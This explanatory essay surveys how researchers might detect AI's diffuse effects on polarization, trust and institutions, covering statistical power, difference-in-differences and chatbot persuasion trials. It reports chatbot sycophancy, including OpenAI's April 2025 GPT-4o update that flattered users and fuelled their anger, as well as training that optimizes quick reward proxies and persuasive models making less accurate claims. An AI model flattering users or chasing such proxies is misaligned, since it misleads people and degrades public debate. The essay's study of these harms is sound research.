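# Detecting AI's effects on public discourse and institutions

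## What population-level effects are and why they matter for correcting AI

Researchers who study AI's effects on public discourse and institutions ask whether chatbots, and the text people produce with them, have changed how whole societies argue, whom they trust, and how well bodies such as courts and scientific journals work. Such changes are hard to see in individual conversations. For example, a chatbot that agrees slightly too readily with its users might give someone who thinks a tax is unfair two good arguments for that view and a weak one against it. The conversation looks harmless, and the user is probably pleased with it. But if tens of millions of people on both sides of every dispute have such conversations every week, the two sides could drift a little further apart each year, and a country's politics could shift without anyone being able to trace the change to a particular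 conversation.

AI researchers call this excess of agreement sycophancy. The drift is only a guess about where sycophancy leads, and it may be wrong. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions from a set of thirty tasks, ranging from investing money to supporting public policies. They asked each person which way they were leaning, then let some of them discuss the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (sd, the usual measure of how widely people differ on an outcome), compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82.3% had predicted the reverse. A more sycophantic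 version of the chatbot weakened the effect, but it still did not push choices apart relative to no chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the useful information in the answers outweighed the flattery. Their participants made one-off choices minutes after a chat, so the study doesn't rule out a slow drift over years. Still, most of the experts got the direction of a sycophantic chatbot's effect wrong, which is a good reason not to predict effects on a population from the tone of individual conversations.

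### Trends and effects

A *population-level effect* is a change in a whole population's average, spread or institutions that would not have happened without the cause in question. A *diffuse effect* is a population-level effect made of changes too small to notice in any one person or case. If the agreeable chatbot does polarize a country, that is a diffuse effect. A software failure that shut every court in the country for a week would be a population-level effect but not a diffuse one, because people would notice it right away.

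The hard words in the definition are "would not have happened without". Suppose that hostility between the supporters of two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100, stood at 60 when chatbots arrived and at 65 four years later. The rise of five points is a trend. To turn it into an effect one needs the *counterfactual*, the score in the fourth year had chatbots never arrived:

effect = observed outcome − counterfactual outcome

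If hostility would have reached 64 without chatbots, the observed level of 65 means they added one point. If it would have reached 67, chatbots lowered hostility by two points, even though it rose over the period. The data show only the actual level, so researchers have to estimate what it would have been without chatbots. Study designs in this field differ mainly in how they make that estimate.

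The obvious ways to estimate AI's effect go wrong because of *confounders*, which are factors that influence both exposure to AI and the outcome, or that change at the same time as exposure, and so can be mistaken for AI's effect. Comparing the years before and after chatbots arrived doesn't separate their effect from that of the elections, wars and changes to social media in the same period. Comparing users with non-users has a similar problem, because people who took up chatbots early probably already differed from the rest in age, education and interest in politics.

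*Interference*, the effect of one person's exposure on other people, distorts comparisons between users and non-users in a different way. If a user repeats a chatbot's argument to a neighbour who has never used one, the neighbour's view may move too, and the gap between them shrinks even though both have changed. In the extreme case, where ideas spread until everyone has moved equally far, comparing users with non-users gives an estimated effect of exactly zero.

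### What researchers measure

Most of the worry concerns polarization, trust, and whether institutions do their job. Researchers can measure all of these only through stand-ins.

*Ideological polarization* is the distance between groups in their political positions. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with policy statements and subtracting one group's average from the other's. *Affective polarization* is hostility towards people of the opposing political side, and researchers generally measure it by asking people to rate how warmly or coldly they feel towards each party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment in which American Democrats and Republicans discussed politics with a chatbot, used several measures in one questionnaire. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about an issue, estimated how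 far Democrats and Republicans would agree with it, and rated their warmth towards both parties. The estimates measure perceived polarization, which can be large where the real distance is small.

None of these numbers measures exactly what people worry about. The measured distance depends on which issues the researcher picks. A person can report very cold feelings toward the other party and still get along well with colleagues who vote for it.

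Trust has a similar problem, since surveys record what people say about their confidence in courts, science or the press. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) argue that a usable baseline would have to record both how common distrust is and its sources, because otherwise a later change can't be traced to its origin. Surveys also can't settle whether a fall in trust is warranted, as it would be if people had noticed that the courts had become worse.

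The obvious way to measure effects on institutions is to use their own records, such as how many papers a journal retracts or how often defendants go free. These records count real events, but retractions rise both when more bad papers get through and when editors start looking harder. No single number can measure something as large as democracy. Lai and colleagues point out that Freedom House uses twenty-five factors to assess how free a country is.

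The philosopher Sven Neth describes the general problem in *Against Proxy Optimization*. People care about education but measure test scores, or care about good research but count citations. Each proxy is related to the value but doesn't fully capture it. People can still use a proxy if they remember this. The danger grows when someone maximizes it, and training an AI system means maximizing a measurable score.

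### The alignment argument about slow feedback

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one part of the usual training, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. This process needs a great many ratings, so they have to be quick and easy to collect. It can therefore use a user's thumbs-up, but not the health of public debate five years later.

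*What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is often cited to explain why this matters for society, though Christiano says none of its concerns are new. In his example, he can convince Bob to vote for Alice by trying many strategies and keeping the ones that work. But trial and error won't let him help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. For that, he has to understand what he is doing and why it should turn out well. Machine learning makes the first kind of task much easier because it can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever raises a measurable score, which widens the gap between how easily people can pursue measurable and unmeasurable goals.

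Christiano allows that people will repair bad proxies for a while. He expects the repairs to get harder as the system grows more complex, and he doubts there will be a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Applied to public discourse, the argument goes like this:

1. Training pushes a model towards behaviour that raises a score developers can compute quickly.
2. Some of that behaviour has slow costs, spread thinly over many people, which the score leaves out.
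3. Developers can still correct the behaviour after release, provided that they see the costs in time and can link them to their cause.
4. A diffuse effect may take years to show, and by then it is mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened in those years.
5. So the behaviour survives, and the next model, trained on similar signals, is likely to have it as well.

Step 3 sometimes works as a safeguard. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The tests before release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's,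 people seemed to like the update. A few expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI could correct this within days because the fault was visible in single conversations. If the same training changes had made the model only a tenth as sycophantic, the A/B test would presumably have looked just as favourable and nobody would have noticed a problem that weekend. Even with full access to its own training process, OpenAI could offer only an early assessment of the cause, which was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model too sycophantic.

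The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Economists have long studied what happens when a principal hires an agent who knows things the principal doesn't. In their models, agents are typically perfectly rational, yet the principal's losses are still limited. Hanson suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch is not obviously worse off with abler ministers. He therefore argues that anyone who thinks AI will be radically different from other agents should have to show why, and that it makes little sense to work on such problems so long before their details are known.

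This is a good answer to the catastrophe in Christiano's post, where people lose control of their society's direction. It is a much weaker answer to steps 1 to 5, which don't depend on how clever the AI is. Hanson himself lists conditions that the literature has found to make agents harder to manage, including noisy information about outcomes and a noisy relation between effort and outcome. A diffuse effect on a country's politics involves a lot of both kinds of noise.

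A more practical objection is that the training signal need not be the only check. Surveys, audits and long studies are too slow and expensive to train a model on, but a society can use them to judge models already in service, and training doesn't reward a model for gaming a check it was never trained on. If these slow checks work, step 4 fails, and so does the argument. Whether they work depends on what researchers can detect.

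### Four questions for any measurement

By the start of 2025, researchers had detected very few population-level effects of AI. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports, published between 2019 and 2024, on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Just over a third raised the concern that AI would undermine democratic decision-making. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and these were one-off surveys or laboratory experiments on questions such as whether people can tell AI-generated content from human work, or whether seeing it affects their memory. Two more proposed ways to measure impact on a society, for example by tracking trust over time. The review predates much of the experimental work on current chatbots, so its counts reflect an early stage of the research.

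Carnegie also held a workshop where sixteen investigators and researchers tried to design measurements for seven feared harms, including AI-assisted scams and bad information during natural disasters. The same four questions came up repeatedly.

Six of the seven scenarios needed a way to recognise AI-generated content, and the available methods are unreliable. People misjudge whether content is AI-generated, classifiers make mistakes, and anyone can remove a watermark. Some study designs avoid this problem because a researcher who randomly assigns access to a chatbot already knows who had it.

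Fraud has a baseline because police and banks recorded it and its costs long before generative AI, so a rise would be detectable. Influence operations have no such baseline, only scattered case studies. Lai and colleagues conclude that testing the fear that fabricated papers will erode trust in science requires two baselines, one for how many unreliable papers there used to be and one for what people thought of science.

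AI's effects are easier to trace in a controlled system than in a sprawling one. A hospital can log each use of AI and follow what happens to the patients. A court keeps records for decades and could require everyone in a case to declare whether they used AI. A democracy is more sprawling and has no comparable record linking uses of AI to their effects.

Factors other than AI can influence an outcome, as in the workshop's example of evacuation before a disaster. Officials can count who left and who stayed, but some people stay because the order never reached them, they can't afford to leave, or they have pets. Researchers would have to account for all of this before blaming a false AI-generated report.

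The last question remains even in the tidier settings. Lai and colleagues suggest comparing court outcomes from before and after AI tools came into use, and excellent records would make that comparison easy. But if a new sentencing law passed in the same year, the records alone would not be enough to tell how much of any change was due to the AI tools.

### How many people use AI for news and politics

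A diffuse effect also requires that enough people are exposed. The best early figure for Britain comes from *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to look up information relevant to their vote.

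Two polls of Americans from 2026 seem to conflict because one measured occasional use of AI for news and the other measured heavier reliance on it. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), an August article from Carnegie, argues for asking AI systems the same questions at regular intervals. It cites a March poll in which 46% of Americans used AI for news at least occasionally and 39% had used it, at least rarely, to understand politics. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports a May Gallup poll in which only 7% relied on AI for news "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

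Most of the disagreement is about what counts as use. In the Gallup poll, 57% did not use AI for news at all, so 43% used it to some degree, which is close to Metaxa and Engler's figure. Two surveys by the polling firm Verasight found similar shares. *Views on AI in elections* (2026), published in April, found that about 56% of adults never used chatbots for political information. *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), published in July, found that 61% never got news from chatbots, 20% rarely did, 15% sometimes did and 4% often did. So roughly two in five American adults have used AI for news or political information at least occasionally, and about one in twenty does so often.

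The higher figure can't rise much until more people use chatbots at all, because Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) put non-users at 51% in February. One poll, reported in the newsletter Anchor Change, is still far below the others. It found that only 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. The figure may be so low because the question brought voting to mind.

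Heavy users matter most for a population-level effect, and there are few of them. If only the 4% of people who often get news from chatbots changed their views, the national average would move by just 4% of their average change.

Search engines make the count less certain because they now show AI-generated answers to people who never asked for a chatbot. Anchor Change cites a poll by the research group Caucus AI in which 62% of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates in the autumn of 2026. Many of them will read AI-written summaries and truthfully tell pollsters, if asked, that they don't use chatbots for politics. A study that puts these people in its unexposed comparison group will tend to underestimate any effect.

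## How many people and how many years a study needs

In a trial where it is clear who was exposed, researchers might pick people at random, have half of them use a chatbot for a month, keep the other half away from it, and then ask everyone the same question about politics. Even if the chatbot had no effect, the two groups' average answers would differ a little by luck, because people differ and each group is only a sample. Luck matters more in a smaller study, so an effect has to be larger to be detectable.

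### The sample-size rule

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. They usually count an effect as detected when the result is *significant* at the 5% level, which means that, without any real effect, chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. These two conventions fix the size of the study:

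1. Measure the outcome in sd. Call the true effect δ (delta) and the number of people in each group n.
2. The average of n people is typically off by 1/√n, and the difference between two such averages by √(2/n). This typical error is the *standard error*.
3. A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
4. Luck will push the estimate above or below the true effect. For the estimate to pass 1.96 in 80% of studies, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the same figure.
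5. So δ = 2.8 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives the rule:

n = 2 × 2.8² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ² people per group

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (sd), slightly less than Conlon and Schwardmann found when people discussed decisions with a chatbot, takes 392 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 sd takes about 6,300 per group, and 0.02 sd takes about 39,000. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

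The rule overstates how many people a study needs if it questions the same people before and after. Political views are fairly stable, so a person's first answer predicts much of the second, and researchers can remove the predictable part. If the two answers correlate at 0.9, only 19% of the variance remains, and the study needs about 7,500 people instead of 39,000. But researchers then have to find the same people again, and the longer they wait, the less well the first answers predict the second.

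### When few people use what they are offered

In the imagined trial, everyone in the first group used the chatbot, but usually some people who have access to a tool ignore it. If one person in five uses the chatbot and it moves each user by 0.02 sd, the group's average moves by only 0.004 sd. The effect is a fifth as large, so the study needs 25 times as many people, about 980,000 per group.

The share of people who use what they are offered is called *take-up*. The World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*, by the economist David McKenzie, explains that the required sample is proportional to 1/p², where p is the difference in take-up between the two groups. A study needs four times as many people at 50% take-up as at full take-up, a hundred times as many at 10%, and four hundred times as many at 5%, a rate seen in some trials of small loans and insurance. J-PAL, a research centre that runs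 trials of anti-poverty programmes, warns that researchers commonly underestimate how much low take-up increases the sample they need.

Because p is the difference in use between the two groups, chatbot use in the comparison group lowers p and also increases the number of people a study needs. Almost anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If researchers encourage one group to use chatbots for political questions and 60% do, but 40% of the other group do so without encouragement, p is again one in five and the study again has to be 25 times as large.

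In polls, 4% of Americans say they often get news from chatbots. If only these people changed their views, by 0.02 standard deviations each, a trial on the general population would need about 25 million people per group, 625 times the original 39,000.

McKenzie later qualified his rule in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. The rule assumes that take-up is unrelated to how strongly a person would respond. If the people who would respond most are also the most likely to take part, the average effect falls more slowly than the rule predicts as take-up drops. In his example, power is 99.7% when everyone takes part. At 50% take-up, it drops to 64.7% if users are a random half, but only to 90.4% if they are the half who respond most. At 5% take-up, power is very low either way. With chatbots, the average effect could also fall faster than the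 rule predicts, if the people whose politics a chatbot could most easily change would never ask it about politics.

Researchers can avoid much of the dilution by studying only people who want the tool. McKenzie suggests advertising a programme to everyone and then choosing by lottery which applicants receive it. The result then describes applicants, so researchers who want to estimate the effect on a whole country also need to know how many people resemble them.

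### Why an effect of 0.02 sd can matter

A shift in opinion of 0.02 sd can matter in an election, even though the same shift in the height of adult men, where one sd is about seven centimetres, would be only about 1.4 millimetres. Opinion varies continuously, but an election counts how many people fall on each side of a line, and many people are close to it.

Suppose voters' positions follow a bell curve and the electorate splits 50–50 at its midpoint. Near the midpoint, each hundredth of a standard deviation (sd) contains about 0.4% of voters. Shifting everyone by 0.02 sd in the same direction therefore moves about 0.8% of voters across the midpoint, and the split becomes 50.8 to 49.2. That is enough to decide a close election, although no voter has moved far enough for them or their friends to notice.

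Pollsters would need about 61,000 respondents in each of two polls to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, a change of 0.8 percentage points. This is more than the 39,000 from the rule because a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how strongly each person leans. Ordinary polls have 1,000 or 1,500 respondents and a margin of error of about three points. Gelman and Carlin call it "essentially impossible" to study effects below one point with surveys of that kind.

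Chatbots may not shift everyone in the same direction. If they moved half the voters 0.02 sd to the left and the other half 0.02 sd to the right, regardless of where each voter started, the election result would stay the same. Comparing averages would not detect these shifts at any sample size, so researchers would have to look at the spread of opinion.

### How long an effect takes to build up

So far the effect has had a fixed size. But the worry about chatbots is mostly about small influences that accumulate, and a study that ends early will measure only part of them. A simple model shows how large that part might be:

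x(t+1) = λx(t) + δ

Here x(t) is the effect after t months of use, starting from zero. Each month adds an amount δ, and people keep a share λ (lambda) of the effect they already had. The rest fades as they forget, hear other views or return to old habits.

In an invented example, each month adds a push of 0.005 sd, and 95% of the existing effect carries over to the next month. The effect is 0.005 sd after one month and 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.005, or 0.00975 sd, after two. It reaches about 0.046 sd after a year and levels off at 0.1 sd, where the 5% that fades each month equals the new push. Researchers who ran a four-week trial would be measuring a twentieth of the long-run effect and might not detect it.

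Retention matters enormously in the long run and not at all in the first month:

| Share retained each month | Effect after one month | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005 sd | 0.010 sd | 0.010 sd |
| 95% | 0.005 sd | 0.046 sd | 0.095 sd |
| 100% | 0.005 sd | 0.060 sd | 0.300 sd |

A perfect four-week trial would measure the same effect in all three rows, though the effects after five years differ by a factor of thirty. To find out which row applies, researchers have to run the trial for longer, or stop the exposure and measure how quickly the effect fades.

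A longer trial also needs fewer people. With 95% retention, detecting the effect takes about 630,000 people per group after one month and about 7,400 after a year. But a year gives the comparison group time to start using chatbots, which reduces the difference in take-up, and gives participants in both groups time to drop out.

The model may also be wrong to assume that the push, δ, stays constant. It could shrink over time if people grow wary of a chatbot's political answers, or grow if they come to trust the chatbot more. A short trial also can't show whether δ changes over a longer period.

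### Why a million posts can count as one observation

The sample-size rule assumes that each person is a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable when researchers assign individuals at random, but not when a whole country gets a chatbot on the same day, as often happens.

Researchers might collect a million posts from a country where a chatbot has just launched and a million from a neighbouring country where it hasn't, then compare how the hostility of posts changes in each. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change over time in a comparison group from the change over the same period in an exposed group. By the rule above, two million posts should be enough to detect a tiny effect.

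But people in one country share a news cycle, an economy and a government, and a bad month makes many of them angrier at once. Economists call such a common movement a shock. Averaging over a million posts removes the differences between individual writers and leaves the shock untouched, a point that *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022) makes about groups of any kind. What the researchers get is:

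estimate = effect + shock in the exposed country − shock in the comparison country

In an invented example comparing two countries, each country's average hostility typically moves by 0.05 sd for reasons specific to that country. With a million posts per country, differences between writers add an error of only about 0.0014 sd to the comparison, while the two countries' own movements together add about 0.07 sd. For 80% power, the effect would have to be 2.8 times that 0.07 sd, or 0.2 sd, and collecting a billion posts wouldn't change this threshold.

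Adding comparison countries helps up to a point. In *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, Conley and Taber show that shocks to the comparison countries average out as more are added, but the exposed country's own shock stays in the estimate. In the example, the error can fall from 0.07 to 0.05 sd and no further. Conley and Taber propose using the comparison groups to estimate how large such shocks usually are, then checking whether the exposed group moved by more than that. The resulting error bars are valid if the exposed country is no more volatile than the others, but they are often wide.

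When only a few groups are exposed, the usual significance tests can go badly wrong without any warning. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data with one exposed group, a hundred comparison groups and no effect. A standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time. A single exposed group can't show how much exposed groups vary, and the standard formula treats that variation as zero. Even with five exposed groups, the false-alarm rate was 15%. The relevant sample size is the number of exposed groups, so a company that tries out a new model in four regions has four exposed observations, however many millions of users live there.

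Time series can also make a sample look larger than it is. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) took wage records of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999 and made up laws that each began in a random year and applied to 25 random states. A sound test should find an "effect" of such laws about 5% of the time. Treating every woman as an independent observation produced one 67.5% of the time. Allowing for shocks shared by women in the same state and year reduced this only to 44%.

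Most of the remaining error came from *serial correlation*, the tendency of one year's value to resemble the last. If wages in a state are unusually high one year, they will probably be high the next year too, so 21 years of data contain far fewer than 21 independent observations. When Bertrand and colleagues instead invented laws that came and went at random from year to year, the false-alarm rate fell to 5%. Trust and partisan hostility are presumably serially correlated too, and chatbots usually remain available after launch, so studies of their effects probably face the same problem.

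One good correction is to average each state's data into one value before the change and one after, which worked well with as few as ten states. But researchers have to know that they need a correction. Bertrand and colleagues surveyed 92 published papers that used the method and found that 65 had a potential serial-correlation problem and only five of those tried to correct it.

### Small studies that find something

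A study that is too small will usually find no significant effect, even when one exists. Readers may take this as evidence that there is no effect, but a null result from 392 people per group is compatible with an effect of 0.02 sd. The few small studies that reach significance by luck cause a different problem.

With 392 people per group, the standard error is about 0.07 sd, so only estimates of at least 0.14 sd in size are significant. If the true effect is 0.02 sd, every significant estimate is at least seven times the size of the true effect. The study has about a 6% chance of reaching significance, and when it does, the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in five.

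Gelman and Carlin examined a study of the 2012 American presidential election, which reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle. The difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 8.1 points. But support for Obama had varied by only seven points over the whole campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took two points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference was two points, a study like this has 6% power. A significant result from it has a 24% chance of having the wrong sign and exaggerates the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

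Exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%. At 80% power, significant results are only 12% too large on average. Gelman and Carlin advise starting from a plausible effect size from outside the study. This is hard for a technology as new as chatbots, because earlier estimates may themselves be exaggerated. A follow-up planned around an exaggerated estimate will be too small, which makes it likely to exaggerate again. For example, someone who plans around a published effect of 0.14 sd will recruit about 800 people per group, when the true effect of 0.02 sd requires 39,000.

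Large replications can expose exaggerated results from underpowered studies. A paper by Biswas, Abell and Chacko in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2023 reported that rounding the corners of a website's square buttons made people click 55% more often. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, tested this with much higher power and found minimal to no effect. Researchers can easily repeat an experiment on button shapes, but they can't repeat a country's first year with chatbots to check a study of its effects.

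### What happened when advertisers tried

Advertisers have faced the same problem for longer, and with more money and better data than most researchers who study political attitudes. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 trials that randomised who could see online display ads from large American retailers and financial firms. The ads cost $2.8 million in total. The median campaign reached over a million people, and the firms could link the ads to each person's purchases or new accounts.

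Shopping is erratic, which made the ads' effect hard to detect. In the typical retail campaign, people spent an average of $7 with the retailer over two weeks, but the standard deviation was $75, because customers buy rarely and then spend a lot. The ads cost 14 cents per person. Assuming that half of each sale is gross profit, the ads had to raise sales by 35 cents per person, or 0.0047 standard deviations, to earn a 25% return.

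By the sample-size rule, detecting this effect takes about 720,000 people per group. Lewis and Rao, using a slightly more lenient test, calculate that a trial with two million people split evenly would detect it about 95% of the time. A trial with 200,000 people, which is still enormous by the standards of social science, would miss it 74% of the time.

The easiest question was whether the ads had any effect, and ten of the 25 trials had enough power to answer it reliably for a campaign that broke even. Only three could reliably tell a 50% return from breaking even. None could do so for a 10% return, which would have required the median retail trial to be 61 times larger. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment is over 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that seemed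 to break even could plausibly have lost half its cost or made a 50% profit.

The comparison with AI isn't exact. An effect of 0.02 sd on political views is four times as large, relative to the spread between people, as the one these advertisers were looking for, so detecting it takes about an eighteenth of the sample. But the data are harder to collect. Shops record purchases automatically, and the advertisers wanted to measure only two weeks of effects, whereas researchers have to survey people repeatedly for years to track trust in courts.

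Lewis and Rao also note that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising. They attribute this to scarce information about its effects, which leaves firms under little pressure to correct a wrong level of spending. The argument about AI training in the previous section implies a similar problem for developers who can't measure the slow harms of a model's behaviour, and who have a less direct financial reason than advertisers to find out.

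### Why very large datasets don't solve the problem

An effect of 0.02 sd may be hard to find even with the enormous number of conversations that AI companies have on record, or the even larger number of posts that social media platforms hold.

A larger sample reduces random error but not *bias*, which is error that pushes every estimate in the same direction. Suppose that chatbot users were already 0.1 sd more hostile to the other party than non-users before they first used a chatbot, and that using one adds 0.02 sd. A comparison of ten million users with ten million non-users would give about 0.12 sd, with a margin of error of less than 0.001 sd. This estimate would look extremely precise but be six times the true effect. A smaller dataset would give the same wrong answer on average, but its wide margin of error would discourage people from relying on it.

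A small effect can be hidden by a small bias. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 for each extra customer, so it breaks even if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. Advertisers aim their ads at likely buyers. If those people were already 10% likelier to buy, Lewis and Rao calculate, the difference between viewers and non-viewers would be about 600 times the effect of the ad. That figure is right only if "10%" means ten percentage points. If it means that 11% of those people would buy anyway, rather than 10%, the difference is 60 times the effect, which is still enough to hide it.

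Some companies measured their ads' effects by comparing people who had seen an ad with people who hadn't. In 2008, the president of comScore, a large data provider, wrote that this comparison was all it took to measure an online ad's effect on sales, and he reported an improvement of 300%. Lewis and Rao, who quote him, reply that if this were true, advertising prices should have been at least ten times higher.

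Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age, education and past behaviour. This works tolerably well when the effect is large compared with whatever they missed. In the typical retail campaign, the ads explained about five millionths of the variation in sales, so an unmeasured factor that explained one ten-thousandth would matter more than the ads. An effect of 0.02 sd between two equal groups explains one ten-thousandth of the variation in the outcome. To detect an effect that small by comparing chatbot users with non-users, researchers would have to measure almost perfectly everything else that separates the two groups, including whatever made some people want a chatbot. If they can assign access at random, they don't need to know what those differences are.

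## Randomised trials of chatbots on individuals

Researchers can easily assign people to a chatbot at random, and they have done so many times. They usually recruit people online, ask how far each person agrees with a political statement, have some of them talk to a chatbot for five or ten minutes while the others do something else, and then ask everyone again. These trials show fairly clearly that a short conversation can change what people say they think, but the implications for a whole country are much less clear.

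### Chatbots told to persuade

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in a national election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. Pro-Trump chatbots also moved Harris voters towards Trump, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to a real campaign, as a press summary from Nature Asia (2025) notes.

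*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Science*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In the last of its three experiments, conversations with leading models moved agreement by 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no persuasive conversation.

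The most persuasive chatbots gave people the most information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point on average. But models told to use facts and evidence were also less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

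Hackenburg and colleagues also compared that version with one from August 2024. The two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. So an update to a product can change how persuasive it is by almost as much as the whole effect on likely Trump voters. Results from GPT-4o, which many of these trials used, may therefore not hold for its successors.

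Researchers disagree about whether a conversation with AI persuades people more than a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If a campaign would otherwise have sent voters a well-written leaflet, switching to a chatbot adds only the difference in persuasion between the two. That difference was about 3 points for GPT-4o in the British study, but it may be close to zero.

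Researchers also can't safely infer a change in behaviour from a change in opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The effects of several persuasion strategies on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, but each strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. Across the study, effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. A trial that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot that gets people to act without changing their minds, or cause alarm about one that changes their minds but not their behaviour.

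A chatbot's persuasiveness also depends on whether people trust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1, which tried to correct an economic belief that most economists reject. Warning people beforehand that the model was biased against their party made it less persuasive. If chatbots acquire a partisan reputation, as newspapers and television channels have, earlier studies will overstate how persuasive they are.

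### Slanted help

Most people use chatbots to find something out or get something written, and the chatbot hasn't been instructed to change their vote. Trials of this kind of use are more relevant to the worry about diffuse effects, because a chatbot can influence people without anyone intending it to.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries based on Wikipedia, while others read summaries by GPT-4o, either in its default style or with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant. All versions were factually accurate. Straight afterwards, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers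 scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, a difference of 0.14 sd. Summaries deliberately written with a liberal slant moved the average twice as far, to 3.67, and those with a conservative slant lowered it to 3.36.

The default result is fragile, though. If the four groups were equal, each had about 480 people, and an estimate had to reach about 0.13 sd to be significant. An estimate of 0.14 is only slightly above that threshold, so it may well exaggerate the true effect. The default summaries had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when analysed separately. Shu and colleagues also tested only two events, although they found that GPT-4o tended to frame a range of similar events in a liberal way.

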